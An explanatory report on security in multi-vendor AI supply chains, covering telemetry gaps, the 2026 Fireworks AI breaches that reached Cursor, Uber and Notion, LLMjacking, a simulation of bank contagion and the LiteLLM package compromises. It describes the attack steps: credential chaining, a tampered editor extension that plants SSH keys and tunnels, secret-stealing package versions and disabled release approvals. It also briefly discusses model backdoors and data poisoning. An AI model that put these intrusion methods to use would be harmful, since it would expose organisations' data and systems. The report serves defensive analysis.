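# Security risks in multi-vendor AI supply chains and the shortage of telemetry for detecting compromise

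## What is an AI supply chain, and what is telemetry?

An AI supply chain is the set of companies, data, models, software and hardware that an AI system depends on. Few organisations that offer an AI product build all of it. A retailer with an assistant on its website usually rents the assistant from a software company. That company may rent a language model from a second company, which runs the model on a third company's machines. Each of these firms holds data or access that belongs to the others, so a compromise (unauthorised access or changes to any part of the chain) can spread well beyond the firm where it began. Detecting a compromise depends on telemetry, the records that running systems produce about themselves, and these records are scattered among the same firms.

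Researchers have only begun to map the chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026 and used a language model to extract the business relationships in them. They identified about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that appeared only once or twice. They call a company "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". The result looks more like a network than a line, because many firms are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. The map is densest around the large model developers, where the search started, and it leaves out private deals, so the real network is certainly bigger.

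### The layers

Chip makers are at the upstream end of the chain. Data vendors, one step later, are more relevant to security. They collect, write or label the material from which models learn, and pass it on as a dataset. One vendor often serves several rivals. For example, Scale AI prepares or labels data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to the dataset that Cen and colleagues built.

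Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models on that data. Training produces weights, the large set of numbers that determines how a model responds. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, giving each customer a key. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

Those downloads mostly come from model hubs, which are public libraries of models. The best known, Hugging Face, holds more than two million, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A download may include code and configuration files along with the weights. Many uploaders take somebody else's model, train it a little further and post the result. The same paper cites earlier research which found that these dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. A user may not know which older models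 a new one descends from.

Running a trained model is called inference. An inference host is a company that runs models on its own or rented machines and sells access to the models. Customers send prompts to the host, which returns the outputs. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out the machines, storage and login systems that inference hosts use, and they are often inference hosts too.

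Connecting software sits between the hosts and the products. A gateway routes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them. Connectors link a model to outside tools and files, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) describes an industry meeting where participants worried that a connector that can pull in internal code or documents enlarges the supply chain without anyone having decided to do so. The last part of the chain is the deployers, the organisations that put a model, usually someone else's, into their own product or operations.

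Datasets, weights and code mostly travel downstream through these layers. Credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that let a person or program into a system) travel in every direction. The deployer gives its model keys to the gateway, and the deployer's customers give the assistant tokens for their order databases and mailboxes. A break-in at a small connecting firm can therefore matter more than the firm's size suggests.

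Governments sort the same chain by component. In October 2025 Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance on supply chain risks that lists six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Australia issued that version alone, but agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it for the March 2026 revision, which added advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform. The October version cited survey findings, including that around 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak and 13% a direct breach of their AI systems. The revision replaced these figures with "the majority" and "several", which is probably as precise as the data allowed.

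Both versions say that organisations need "full visibility" of their AI systems and suppliers, including subcontractors, to manage the risk, which is a lot to ask of customers even for a very ordinary product.

### One question to a customer-service assistant

Fin is an assistant that answers customers' questions on behalf of other businesses. Its maker, long known as Intercom, renamed itself after the product, and Salesforce completed its purchase of the company on 10 September 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*. Fin has more than 30,000 business customers. Its supplier documents still use the name Intercom.

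Suppose a shopper uses the Intercom chat on a shop's website to ask why a refund hasn't arrived. Intercom's *Subprocessors List* (2026) lists the outside companies that may handle personal data on Intercom's behalf, which are called subprocessors. Ably, a messaging firm, helps deliver the chat in real time. Amazon hosts and stores customer data, PlanetScale provides the database, and Snowflake runs the data warehouse. If the shopper had emailed instead, Mailgun or SparkPost could have carried the reply. Twilio handles text messages and phone calls.

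Next, according to Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, Fin searches approved help articles, past conversations and data about the customer, then decides whether the question calls for an action in a connected system. For a refund, that could mean querying the shop's payment provider, which adds another company to the supply chain.

Next a model writes the answer. Until recently that model came from one of the big developers, first OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. By March 2026, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, the company's own model, Apex, was handling almost all English-language chat and email. Doyle (2025) writes in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that Intercom's current custom models for Fin all start from open-weight models and run on its Amazon infrastructure. Intercom declined to tell VentureBeat which open-weight model Apex is built on (*Intercom's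 new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*), so the shop cannot trace its assistant back to the developer who first trained it.

Intercom's product still uses outside models. Sher's *Intercom AI Products* lists Anthropic's models, accessed both directly and through Amazon's Bedrock service, and OpenAI's, accessed both directly and through Microsoft Azure. It also lists Google and the speech company ElevenLabs. Intercom may combine several of these models in one product, and customers cannot choose among them.

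That makes fourteen outside companies for a shop whose data is stored in the United States, and each has suppliers of its own. OpenAI (2026) lists nineteen, six of them for cloud infrastructure. Five firms (Amazon, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Snowflake) appear on both lists, so there are fewer distinct suppliers than the totals suggest. The supply chain also contains a loop, because OpenAI uses Intercom for customer support, along with Salesforce, which now owns Intercom. The shopper's question does not travel around this loop, since OpenAI shares with its support vendors only what its own customers choose to include in a support case, but OpenAI and Intercom still depend on each other.

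These lists leave out parts of the chain. They cover firms that handle customers' personal data, so they omit the vendor that labelled the training set years earlier and the hub that supplied the weights. Intercom's list includes no gateway or specialist inference host, while *AI Subprocessors* (2026), from the much smaller firm Twism, includes a gateway, OpenRouter, and a specialist inference host, Fireworks AI. Suppliers also hire their own suppliers. In the *Data Processing Addendum* of Sierra, another customer-service AI company, the customer simply acknowledges that subprocessors may engage further vendors.

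### How it differs from an ordinary software supply chain

Conventional software has long had a similarly tangled supply chain. Programmers build their products from packages that strangers wrote, and attackers plant malicious code in those packages. AI systems inherit this problem. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites research finding that language-model projects frequently depend on packages with known vulnerabilities.

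AI supply chains add a component that nobody can read, the model's trained weights. A program's behaviour is written in its source code, so a reviewer with enough time can compare two versions line by line and find the change. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls code and similar files symbolic artifacts. It contrasts them with trained artifacts such as weights, whose behaviour emerges from data and a partly random training process and which inspection alone cannot reveal. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, will expose a change to a single number in the weights, so the paper goes too far when it claims that defenders cannot verify trained artifacts by hash as they can symbolic ones. But a matching hash only shows that two copies are the same. If the original contained a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present,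 every faithful copy contains it too, and an engineer cannot look for it by reading the file as they could with code.

Removing a bad part is also harder. An engineer can delete a malicious package and rebuild the program, but a poisoned dataset's influence is spread through the model's weights, and the clean remedy is to retrain the model without that data. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) compares this to a blended soup.

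The other novelty is that customer data flows back up the chain. Doyle explains that Intercom trains its models on logs of Fin's conversations after removing names and other identifiers. It excludes trial accounts and customers with European or Australian hosting, among others, and any customer may opt out. Otherwise, a shopper's complaint about a refund can become training material for an assistant that serves thousands of other businesses. Intercom's contracts forbid the outside model providers from training on Fin's inputs or outputs.

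Such loops are common. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that they prevent tracing, because one model's outputs become another's training data and carry no mark of where they came from. The loops also make data poisoning possible, which means planting material to change what a model learns, because anyone who can talk to the assistant can write text that may end up in a training set.

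### Five kinds of telemetry

Nobody can tell from a model's file how it will behave, so defenders rely heavily on records of what the system did. These records fall into five kinds.

Access and identity logs record who signed in, with which credential, from what address, and what they then opened. Network and system logs record connections between machines, the volume of data moved, the programs that started and the files that changed. Both are long-established security tools, and companies often rely on specialist vendors for them, so the records that would reveal a break-in have their own supply chain. OpenAI authenticates users through Okta. DeepConverse, which sells support automation, lists the monitoring company Datadog in *Subprocessors* as collecting and analysing its logs.

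Prompts and outputs are the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. They are the most direct record of what someone asked a model to do, and the most sensitive, because customers type their names, addresses and medical complaints into prompts. Retention practices vary widely. OneSignal, a messaging company, keeps logs of AI conversations in a Google database for up to 90 days (*List of subprocessors*, 2026). Intercom's outside model providers work under zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing. Sher presents this as a protection for customers, which it is, but it also leaves the provider with no text to examine after an incident.

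An agent trace is the step-by-step record of one AI task, including the prompts, the outputs and every call to an outside tool. Traces matter more as assistants move from answering questions to taking actions. A log of outputs would contain only Fin's reply about the refund, whereas a trace would also show the help article Fin read, the order it looked up and its request to the payment system to send money. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), tool-call traces, prompts and serving logs make up much of the evidence available to a company investigating a model it rents. Such a company typically has neither the weights nor the training data.

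Billing and usage data are the most basic kind of telemetry. They record how many requests each API key made, when, how much text the model processed, and at what price, but not the content itself. A host that deletes every prompt must still count usage to send an invoice, so these records tend to survive when others don't. Heavy use of a stolen key shows up in them as unexplained charges.

A single refund question can leave a record in all five. Different companies hold these records under different identifiers, so an investigator has to match them by time and account to reconstruct what happened.

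### Theft and alteration

The records that matter depend on what the intruder did. An intruder who steals data or access copies something without changing the original, while one who alters a model, dataset or program leaves a changed object behind. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly separates exposure of training data from the poisoning of data and models.

Copying data doesn't change it, so inspecting a customer database won't reveal that someone stole a copy. The evidence is in records of how data was read, moved and used, which might show a login from an unfamiliar address, an unusually large transfer or a jump in usage. If nobody kept those records, the first sign may be the data turning up for sale. Even good access logs can miss some thefts. The Australian guidance describes attacks that extract training data from a model by questioning it. An attacker can do this with an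 ordinary account, without breaking into anything, so only the prompts and outputs, or perhaps the number of requests, would look unusual.

Altering a file leaves evidence in the file itself, at least in principle, so a defender can look for it long after the logs have expired. Comparing the file's hash with that of a trusted copy will expose tampering in transit or storage but, as the Australian agency points out, not tampering that took place before the publisher computed the hash. For model weights, the remaining option is to test the model's behaviour and watch its outputs, but a model with a well-made backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. Logs of who wrote to the file, and when, are then the best lead.

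The two often occur in sequence. An attacker steals a developer's publishing credential, then uses it to release an altered version of the software. The publishing system records a valid login and a routine release, and the new file's hash matches the published one.

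## How does a break-in at one AI vendor reach its customers?

A vendor that does AI work for another company needs access to some of that company's data or systems, and an intruder at the vendor can use the same access. The customer may have uploaded files to the vendor, stored keys there so that the vendor's programs can call other services, or issued the vendor a key to storage that the customer runs itself. In each case, the intruder can get at the customer's data without breaking through the customer's own defences.

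A storage system cannot identify who is using a key. It checks that the key is valid and has permission to open the file, then records a successful request under the vendor's name. The customer can restrict the key to the vendor's network addresses so that a stolen copy fails anywhere else. This is worth doing, but it does little against an intruder working from the vendor's own machines, because those requests come from allowed addresses.

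### The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is an inference host that runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor and productivity software company Notion. Its investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Intruders got into its systems twice in October.

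*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the public statements of Fireworks and three affected customers, Cursor, Uber and Notion. Two news reports, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) and the Chinese-language *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), add details from Fireworks' bulletins. The other dates below come from Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* and Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

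| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds unauthorised use of its internal credentials | David |
| 7 October | An intruder uses a vendor's credentials to reach Uber's data | David, from Uber's Iowa filing |
| 9 October | The vendor tells Uber, which cuts its data connections. Fireworks publishes its first bulletin | David; 杨 |
| 23 October | An outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a security incident | David |
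| 24 October | The intruder goes through that provider to Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks detects this the same day | Greig; 杨 |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours | Cursor |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data | Notion |
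| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the data may include customers' data | Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes wider findings. Notion contacts affected customers | Greig; Notion |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general | David |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account of the attack | Cursor |

In the first intrusion, the intruder used Fireworks' own credentials. According to David, the company had not said by mid-November how the intruder obtained them, so nobody outside can tell how long the misuse had gone on before 6 October. The credentials let the intruder read environment variables, the settings that a program loads when it starts, in jobs that customers ran to evaluate models. Customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in those settings, so the intruder obtained many more credentials, each giving access to something outside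 Fireworks.

In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. A month later, with help from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it had found that the breach also exposed account and billing information. The billing records included invoices, balances and usage, but not card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. The intruder had also taken secrets, datasets and the weights of unfinished models from a limited set of accounts.

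The second intrusion began at an outside cloud provider, which Fireworks has not named, that rented it research machines. After the security incident at the provider on 23 October, the intruder used the provider to get into those machines and ran an unauthorised program that exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose story Claims Journal carried, that tens of thousands of files were involved, some of them containing customer data. Fireworks noticed the intrusion within a day, much faster than most companies do, but the files were still taken. It has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

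According to 杨, Fireworks also stressed that its inference service keeps no prompts or outputs by default and that it had no evidence of a leak from live traffic. This may well be true, but the policy didn't protect customers who had left datasets or keys with the company. Zero data retention doesn't cover files that customers upload for a training or evaluation job, because those files have to stay on the host's machines at least until the job is done.

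### Cursor: from a storage key to a tampered extension

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. It shared data with Fireworks through a storage bucket, a container for files in the cloud, and had given Fireworks a key to it. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed this key and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

The bucket held agent traces, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which excludes their sessions from training. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, so its trace can include any password or key it encounters. Cursor had failed to remove some of these. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, but the attacker needed only a few working credentials.

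Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor's staff used. The tools contained archived source code, customer support conversations, usage figures, summaries of some agent sessions, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team, presumably while asking for help. At each stage, the attacker found the means to go further in records that had been kept for ordinary reasons.

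In the last stage, the attacker moved from theft to altering software. Cursor runs a marketplace for extensions, small programs that add features to its editor. It takes them from Open VSX, a public registry, and serves users cached copies. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into this cache. Users who requested the real extension by name could receive the altered one. Open VSX never held the malicious version, so comparing the cached copies with their source should have exposed the change.

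Cursor's *Security notice*, dated the same day, describes what the extension did on a user's machine:

- It collected the machine's name, the username, the public network address and similar details, and sent them to the attacker's server.
- It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in remotely over SSH, a standard tool for controlling one computer from another.
- It tried to switch on the machine's SSH service and open a tunnel through which the attacker could connect.
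- It installed scripts that retried the tunnel about every 60 seconds and kept running after a user removed the extension.

The attacker labelled the key "svc-telemetry", a name that an administrator might mistake for part of a monitoring tool. Cursor says the remote login failed in nearly all cases because of errors in the code and the lack of administrator rights on most machines. The extension still planted the key and reported back. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that outside researchers at Phorion and OpenSourceMalware found the same key and tunnel code in the altered file. They traced both to a loader that the attacker had inserted at the top of the extension's main script. At most 5,000 users downloaded the malicious copy, and the attacker did not necessarily control all of their machines.

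Cursor had given the Fireworks key read-only access. This sensible precaution stopped the attacker from changing anything in the bucket, but it could not limit what the attacker did with the credentials found inside. A key's permissions are a good guide to how dangerous it is only if the data it can read contains no other keys.

Cursor says its own monitoring detected the attack. It does not say which record revealed the attacker, or give a date for the first access or the detection, so its account doesn't show how long the attacker went undetected. The order of events in the account suggests that staff had already begun revoking credentials when the tampered extension appeared, which would mean they had missed at least one. But on 13 November Cursor described its investigation as two weeks old, which would mean it began close to the day the extension appeared. The only interval Cursor gives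 precisely is when the marketplace served the malicious copy, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October.

Fireworks had found misuse of its credentials 23 days before that. Cursor does not mention a warning from Fireworks in its account. Cursor has since stopped using Fireworks for inference, replaced all the credentials in its internal systems, and restricted more of its suppliers' access by network location.

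### Uber: valid credentials and no alert

Uber had set up cloud storage for a vendor to work on its data, which included images of drivers' licences. Uber's notices did not name the vendor, but the company later confirmed that it was Fireworks, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. The intruder used the vendor's credentials to open the images and extract names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reported that the breach affected 149,346 people in the United States. The credentials did not open any other Uber systems, so the breach was limited to that storage.

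Uber's security systems raised no alert. The company says this was because the intruder logged in with valid credentials. That explains why a check on logins failed, but the intruder's activity after login could still have been abnormal. A rule that monitored how many files were read, or from what address, might have caught the theft. It might also have failed if the vendor routinely read licence images in bulk from the same machines.

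Reports of the breach differ on which account the intruder entered. Bureau of AI says it was Uber's account with the vendor, while CyberSec24 says it was an Uber cloud storage account. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* supports the second description and adds that Uber's own cloud security team managed the environment under the company's usual procedures. If that is right, Uber had access to the relevant records and controlled the system that produced them, but its alerts were set up to detect something else.

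The vendor, rather than Uber, noticed the intrusion, and it warned Uber quickly. According to David's summary of Uber's filing with the Iowa attorney general, the intruder used the credentials on 7 October and the vendor told Uber on 9 October. The warning probably followed Fireworks' discovery that someone was misusing its internal credentials, although neither company has described the record that linked this misuse to Uber's data.

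Fireworks found the misuse and began containing it on 6 October, the day before the intruder reached Uber's data. Unless the dates in the filings are imprecise, at least one credential still worked after Fireworks knew it had a problem. A vendor in that position has to work out which of its credentials the intruder holds and which customers' data each one gives access to. Meanwhile, the customers did not know about the misuse, though they could have shut off access at their end in minutes.

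Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks as soon as it heard about the break-in, and filed notices with the state attorneys general 32 days later, on 10 November.

### Notion: chat transcripts and a week of revised notices

Notion used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and to sort conversations for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. The exposed data included transcripts of chats with Notion's assistant, used for Insights. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts were not labeled with who wrote them or where, and none included the results of tool calls, so they revealed less than the full traces Cursor lost. But people paste passwords and keys into chats, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any they had pasted.

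Notion learned of the breach from Fireworks in stages and detected nothing itself. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data. Notion examined the set, found only synthetic test data, and concluded that no customer data was involved. It still disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks said customer data might be involved. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion found the transcripts in it and wrote to its customers the next day.

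Notion doesn't say which of the two intrusions exposed the transcripts. If it was the second, on 24 October, Notion received its first warning nine days later and its customers were told after 16 days. If it was the misuse that Fireworks found on 6 October, the delays were at least 27 and 34 days. Notion depended on Fireworks to learn what had been taken. Its prompt decision to disconnect and delete was a good one, but it could not recover data that the intruder had already copied.

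In this incident, vendors' first notices were too narrow. Fireworks initially listed secrets, then added billing records, datasets and model weights. Cursor initially named one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313, and said it had no evidence of others, but later added 2.1.312. Investigators report what they have confirmed, and logs take time to read, so these changes don't imply bad faith. A customer should treat a vendor's first notice as a minimum and replace every key the vendor held, not only those the notice lists.

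As David pointed out on 15 November, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. The date in Uber's filing fits the first intrusion. Notion's warnings came after the second, but investigators were still finding new effects of the first, so the timing is weak evidence of which one was responsible. Cursor gives no date for the theft of its data. Fireworks has linked the early October incident to a criminal group but, according to Claims Journal, did not say who was responsible for the later one.

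### Stealing model access to resell it

Fireworks says the evidence points to a financially motivated group engaged in "LLMjacking", the theft of access to language models to use or sell it. The thief obtains a key to a company's model account, then sells access to other people, often through an illicit gateway that forwards their requests under the stolen key. Buyers get a capable model at a discount, and the thief profits at almost any price because the company that owns the key is billed for the computing.

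The practice resembles cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but it costs victims more money more quickly. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident response arm, handled several cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Greig quotes its findings from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). In individual cases fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. At $100,000 a day, charges take ten days to reach $1 million, so either the thieves spent considerably faster than that or the access stayed open for more than a week.

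These are the worst cases from one company's investigations, so they do not show what a typical theft costs or how common such thefts are. A victim would be less likely to hire Mandiant if the thief kept the spending low enough to blend in with normal use.

Google's researchers also describe groups that break in and hand the access to others, who resell it. They expect criminals to target exposed API tokens and flaws in the software that routes requests between models, which would include gateways such as LiteLLM.

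An inference host is an obvious target for such a group because it has computing power to steal and holds many customers' keys, some of which open accounts with other model providers. Reselling model access is a less convincing motive for the rest of the October events, since it doesn't require driver's licences, and a backdoor on a programmer's computer is an indirect way to get model access. However, a group searching for keys might copy any storage it can open, and programmers' machines are good places to look for more keys. Alternatively, a second group may have bought the first group's access and had other plans for it.

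Unlike the theft of chat transcripts, the resale of stolen model access shows up in the victim's billing records. A company that monitors only its spending will miss the copying of its data, even if it catches the same thief using its models.

### A simulated compromise in the banking system

Cursor, Uber and Notion lost data, and Cursor had to shut down some services temporarily, but none of them depends on the others to stay in business. Banks lend to one another, so trouble at one can cause losses at the next. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, September 2026) simulates what might happen if many banks relied on the same compromised AI vendor. The simulated system has 220 banks and 60 AI vendors. The average bank used about eleven vendors. The median vendor served 32 banks and the largest served 194. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting financial crime.

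Each run starts with one compromised vendor and covers 25 to 30 days. Three rules determine what happens next.

1. **Vendor to vendor.** At each step a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting any other vendor with which it shares a customer. It also has an 18% chance of recovering, which stands for the release of a fix.
2. **Vendor to bank.** A compromised vendor may impair the banks it serves. The probability at each step is 6 × (s/A) × (0.5 + d), where s is the bank's exposure to the vendor, A is the bank's assets, and d is a score from 0 to 1 for how heavily the bank depends on AI. Each hit adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to the bank's impairment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
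3. **Bank to bank.** Once impairment reaches 0.40, the bank passes losses to the banks exposed to it, equal to 55% of the exposure multiplied by the level of impairment. A bank defaults when the losses arriving from others exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

The results depend heavily on which vendor is compromised first. The figures are averages over 150 runs in all.

| First vendor compromised | Vendors infected at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Banks defaulting | Loss ($ billion) |
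|---|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Medium criticality | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Low criticality | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Vendors in the top group scored about three times as high on criticality as those in the middle group, but compromising one caused about eight times the loss because its customers included more of the very large banks. Compromising two top vendors at once raised the average loss to about $3 trillion, while compromising ten minor vendors at once caused almost no loss. When Leytes doubled the time that vendors took to issue a fix, the average loss from compromising a top vendor rose by 45%.

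Leytes warns against reading the dollar figures as forecasts, since the data is synthetic and not matched to any country or vendor. A few widely shared vendors plausibly account for most of the danger, but this result follows fairly directly from how the model distributes customers among vendors.

The first rule, which lets a compromise spread between vendors merely because they share a customer, is the hardest to accept. On average each vendor shares a customer with 41 others, so a single compromised vendor would infect about 0.10 × 41 / 0.18, or 23, others if all of them were still vulnerable, compared with the usual estimate of 12 to 18 for measles. Leytes acknowledges that real intruders move through shared code and login systems, not through shared customers as such. The Cursor attack is partly similar because the attacker went from Fireworks through Cursor's data to the other online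 tools Cursor used. But the attacker entered Cursor's accounts in those tools, which is far less than taking over the companies that make them.

In the simulation, every compromise also impairs a bank in the same way, whether the vendor goes offline, loses data or has a model that gives corrupted answers. The Fireworks breaches were mainly thefts of data and keys. A bank that suffered the same losses as Notion would have to send notification letters and change passwords, but its fraud screening would still work. A corrupted model is closer to what the simulation describes, and a bank using one might make poor decisions for weeks before the losses appeared in its accounts.

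Leytes then asked whether supervisors could identify the most dangerous vendors in advance. A second model ranked vendors using their characteristics, their links to banks and records of past incidents, including how severe these were and how long they took to detect. Given one vendor that would set off a cascade and one that wouldn't, the model ranked the dangerous one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the incident records, this fell to 77%.

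This result is weak evidence for the value of telemetry because the experiment was almost certain to produce it. The formula that decided which incidents led to a cascade included the severity of the incident, the criticality of the vendor and its delay in issuing fixes, and the ranking model received all three as inputs. Leytes concedes that using the simulator's own labels biases the results upwards. A fair test would need the incident histories of real vendors and a list of the banks that depend on each vendor. Supervisors are only starting to collect those lists.

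## How does malicious code spread through shared AI software and model files?

An attacker can put malicious code into a package or model file that many organisations download and run on their own machines. These organisations may never have given the publisher any data or access, unlike Fireworks' customers, who lost data because they had left files or keys with a vendor. The publisher of free software often doesn't know who its users are, so it cannot warn them individually.

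### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call more than 100 model services in one common format. Companies use it to set budgets and keep logs in one place. Its server also stores the keys for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon in a database, as PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains, so a break-in at one server exposes every model account behind it.

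A gateway also handles every prompt and answer. An intruder who controls it could read or change them in transit, and the changes might be hard to notice. An accidental bug in July 2026 illustrates this difficulty. LiteLLM reported that two versions of its gateway moved some instructions to a different place in requests to Claude models on Amazon's service. The answers stayed correct and no errors appeared, but the move broke caching, which lets a provider reuse its earlier work on a repeated prompt. The only symptoms were the caching figures and higher bills, with some customers' daily spending doubling or tripling.

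The gateway's logs can also leak keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some customers' custom safety filters caused the gateway to copy API keys in plain text into its spending logs and traces for monitoring tools, where anyone with access to the monitoring data could read the keys.

Malicious code added to shared software reaches everyone who installs it, and attackers poisoned LiteLLM this way twice in 2026. Some attackers instead target running gateways directly. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes a flaw in how the LiteLLM gateway checks a user's key, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. An attacker who uses such a flaw has to find and enter each gateway separately.

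### March 2026: a tampered security scanner

The first attack reached LiteLLM through Aqua Security's Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system, which tests and packages each new release. The criminal group TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, and the build system automatically installed the compromised version, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). Trend Micro points out that security tools in a build system have the same access as the tools that publish the software. The attacker obtained a credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages.

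On 24 March the attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing its source code and normal release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in the gateway's server program and ran only when someone started the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a startup file, which Python reads every time it starts, even to run a program unrelated to LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

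PyPI blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The security company Sonatype put the exposure at two hours or more, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check whether they were affected. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the packages it needs, were not affected because the image specified the exact version of each package. Others may have installed LiteLLM without choosing to, because other packages depend on it. CryptoSlate counts 2,337 such packages on PyPI, 88% of which accepted the malicious versions.

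The number of victims is uncertain. CloudSEK, a security company, estimated that the March attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Salesforce may be among those affected. CloudSEK calls these figures reconstructed exposure and says they need independent verification. They count the organisations and pipelines that could have run the malicious code, not confirmed thefts. The pipeline figure is about nine times the 46,996 direct downloads that CryptoSlate reports for the first 46 minutes. The size of the gap suggests that many of those pipelines never received the malicious code, although one download can supply several pipelines through a company's internal cache.

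A company trying to find out whether it was a victim needed its old build logs. LiteLLM published two scripts, contributed by a user, that search such logs for the malicious version numbers. The scripts skip any build whose log has expired or can't be read by the person running them, and can still report no matches, even if the company kept no logs at all. By default, the search also stops at 12:44 UTC, more than three hours before the end of the period given in LiteLLM's advice.

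Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

The second attack began with a mistake, according to LiteLLM's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). On 27 May, a configuration file containing a master key to an internal system for running AI agents was added to one of LiteLLM's public code repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked its keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. Overwriting the file did not remove copies that other people had already made.

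The key still worked 136 days later. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the agent system, which proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The system needed only a GitHub token with narrow permissions, but LiteLLM had given it one belonging to the owner of the company's entire GitHub organisation, so the attacker now controlled every repository. GitHub does not ask for a second login factor when someone uses a token of this kind, even for sensitive changes.

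The attacker then added automated jobs to internal repositories. When GitHub ran these jobs, they sent out the secrets stored for LiteLLM's build system, including two engineers' tokens and keys to several other internal systems. In those systems, the attacker looked mainly for more keys to AI models.

After March, LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter approvals. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository, but at first could not get the change approved. The attacker then used an owner's token to switch off the rules, which owners are able to do.

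A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, staff had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, allowing any two engineers to publish a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office rule anyway, so relaxing it made the attack easier but probably did not determine whether it succeeded.

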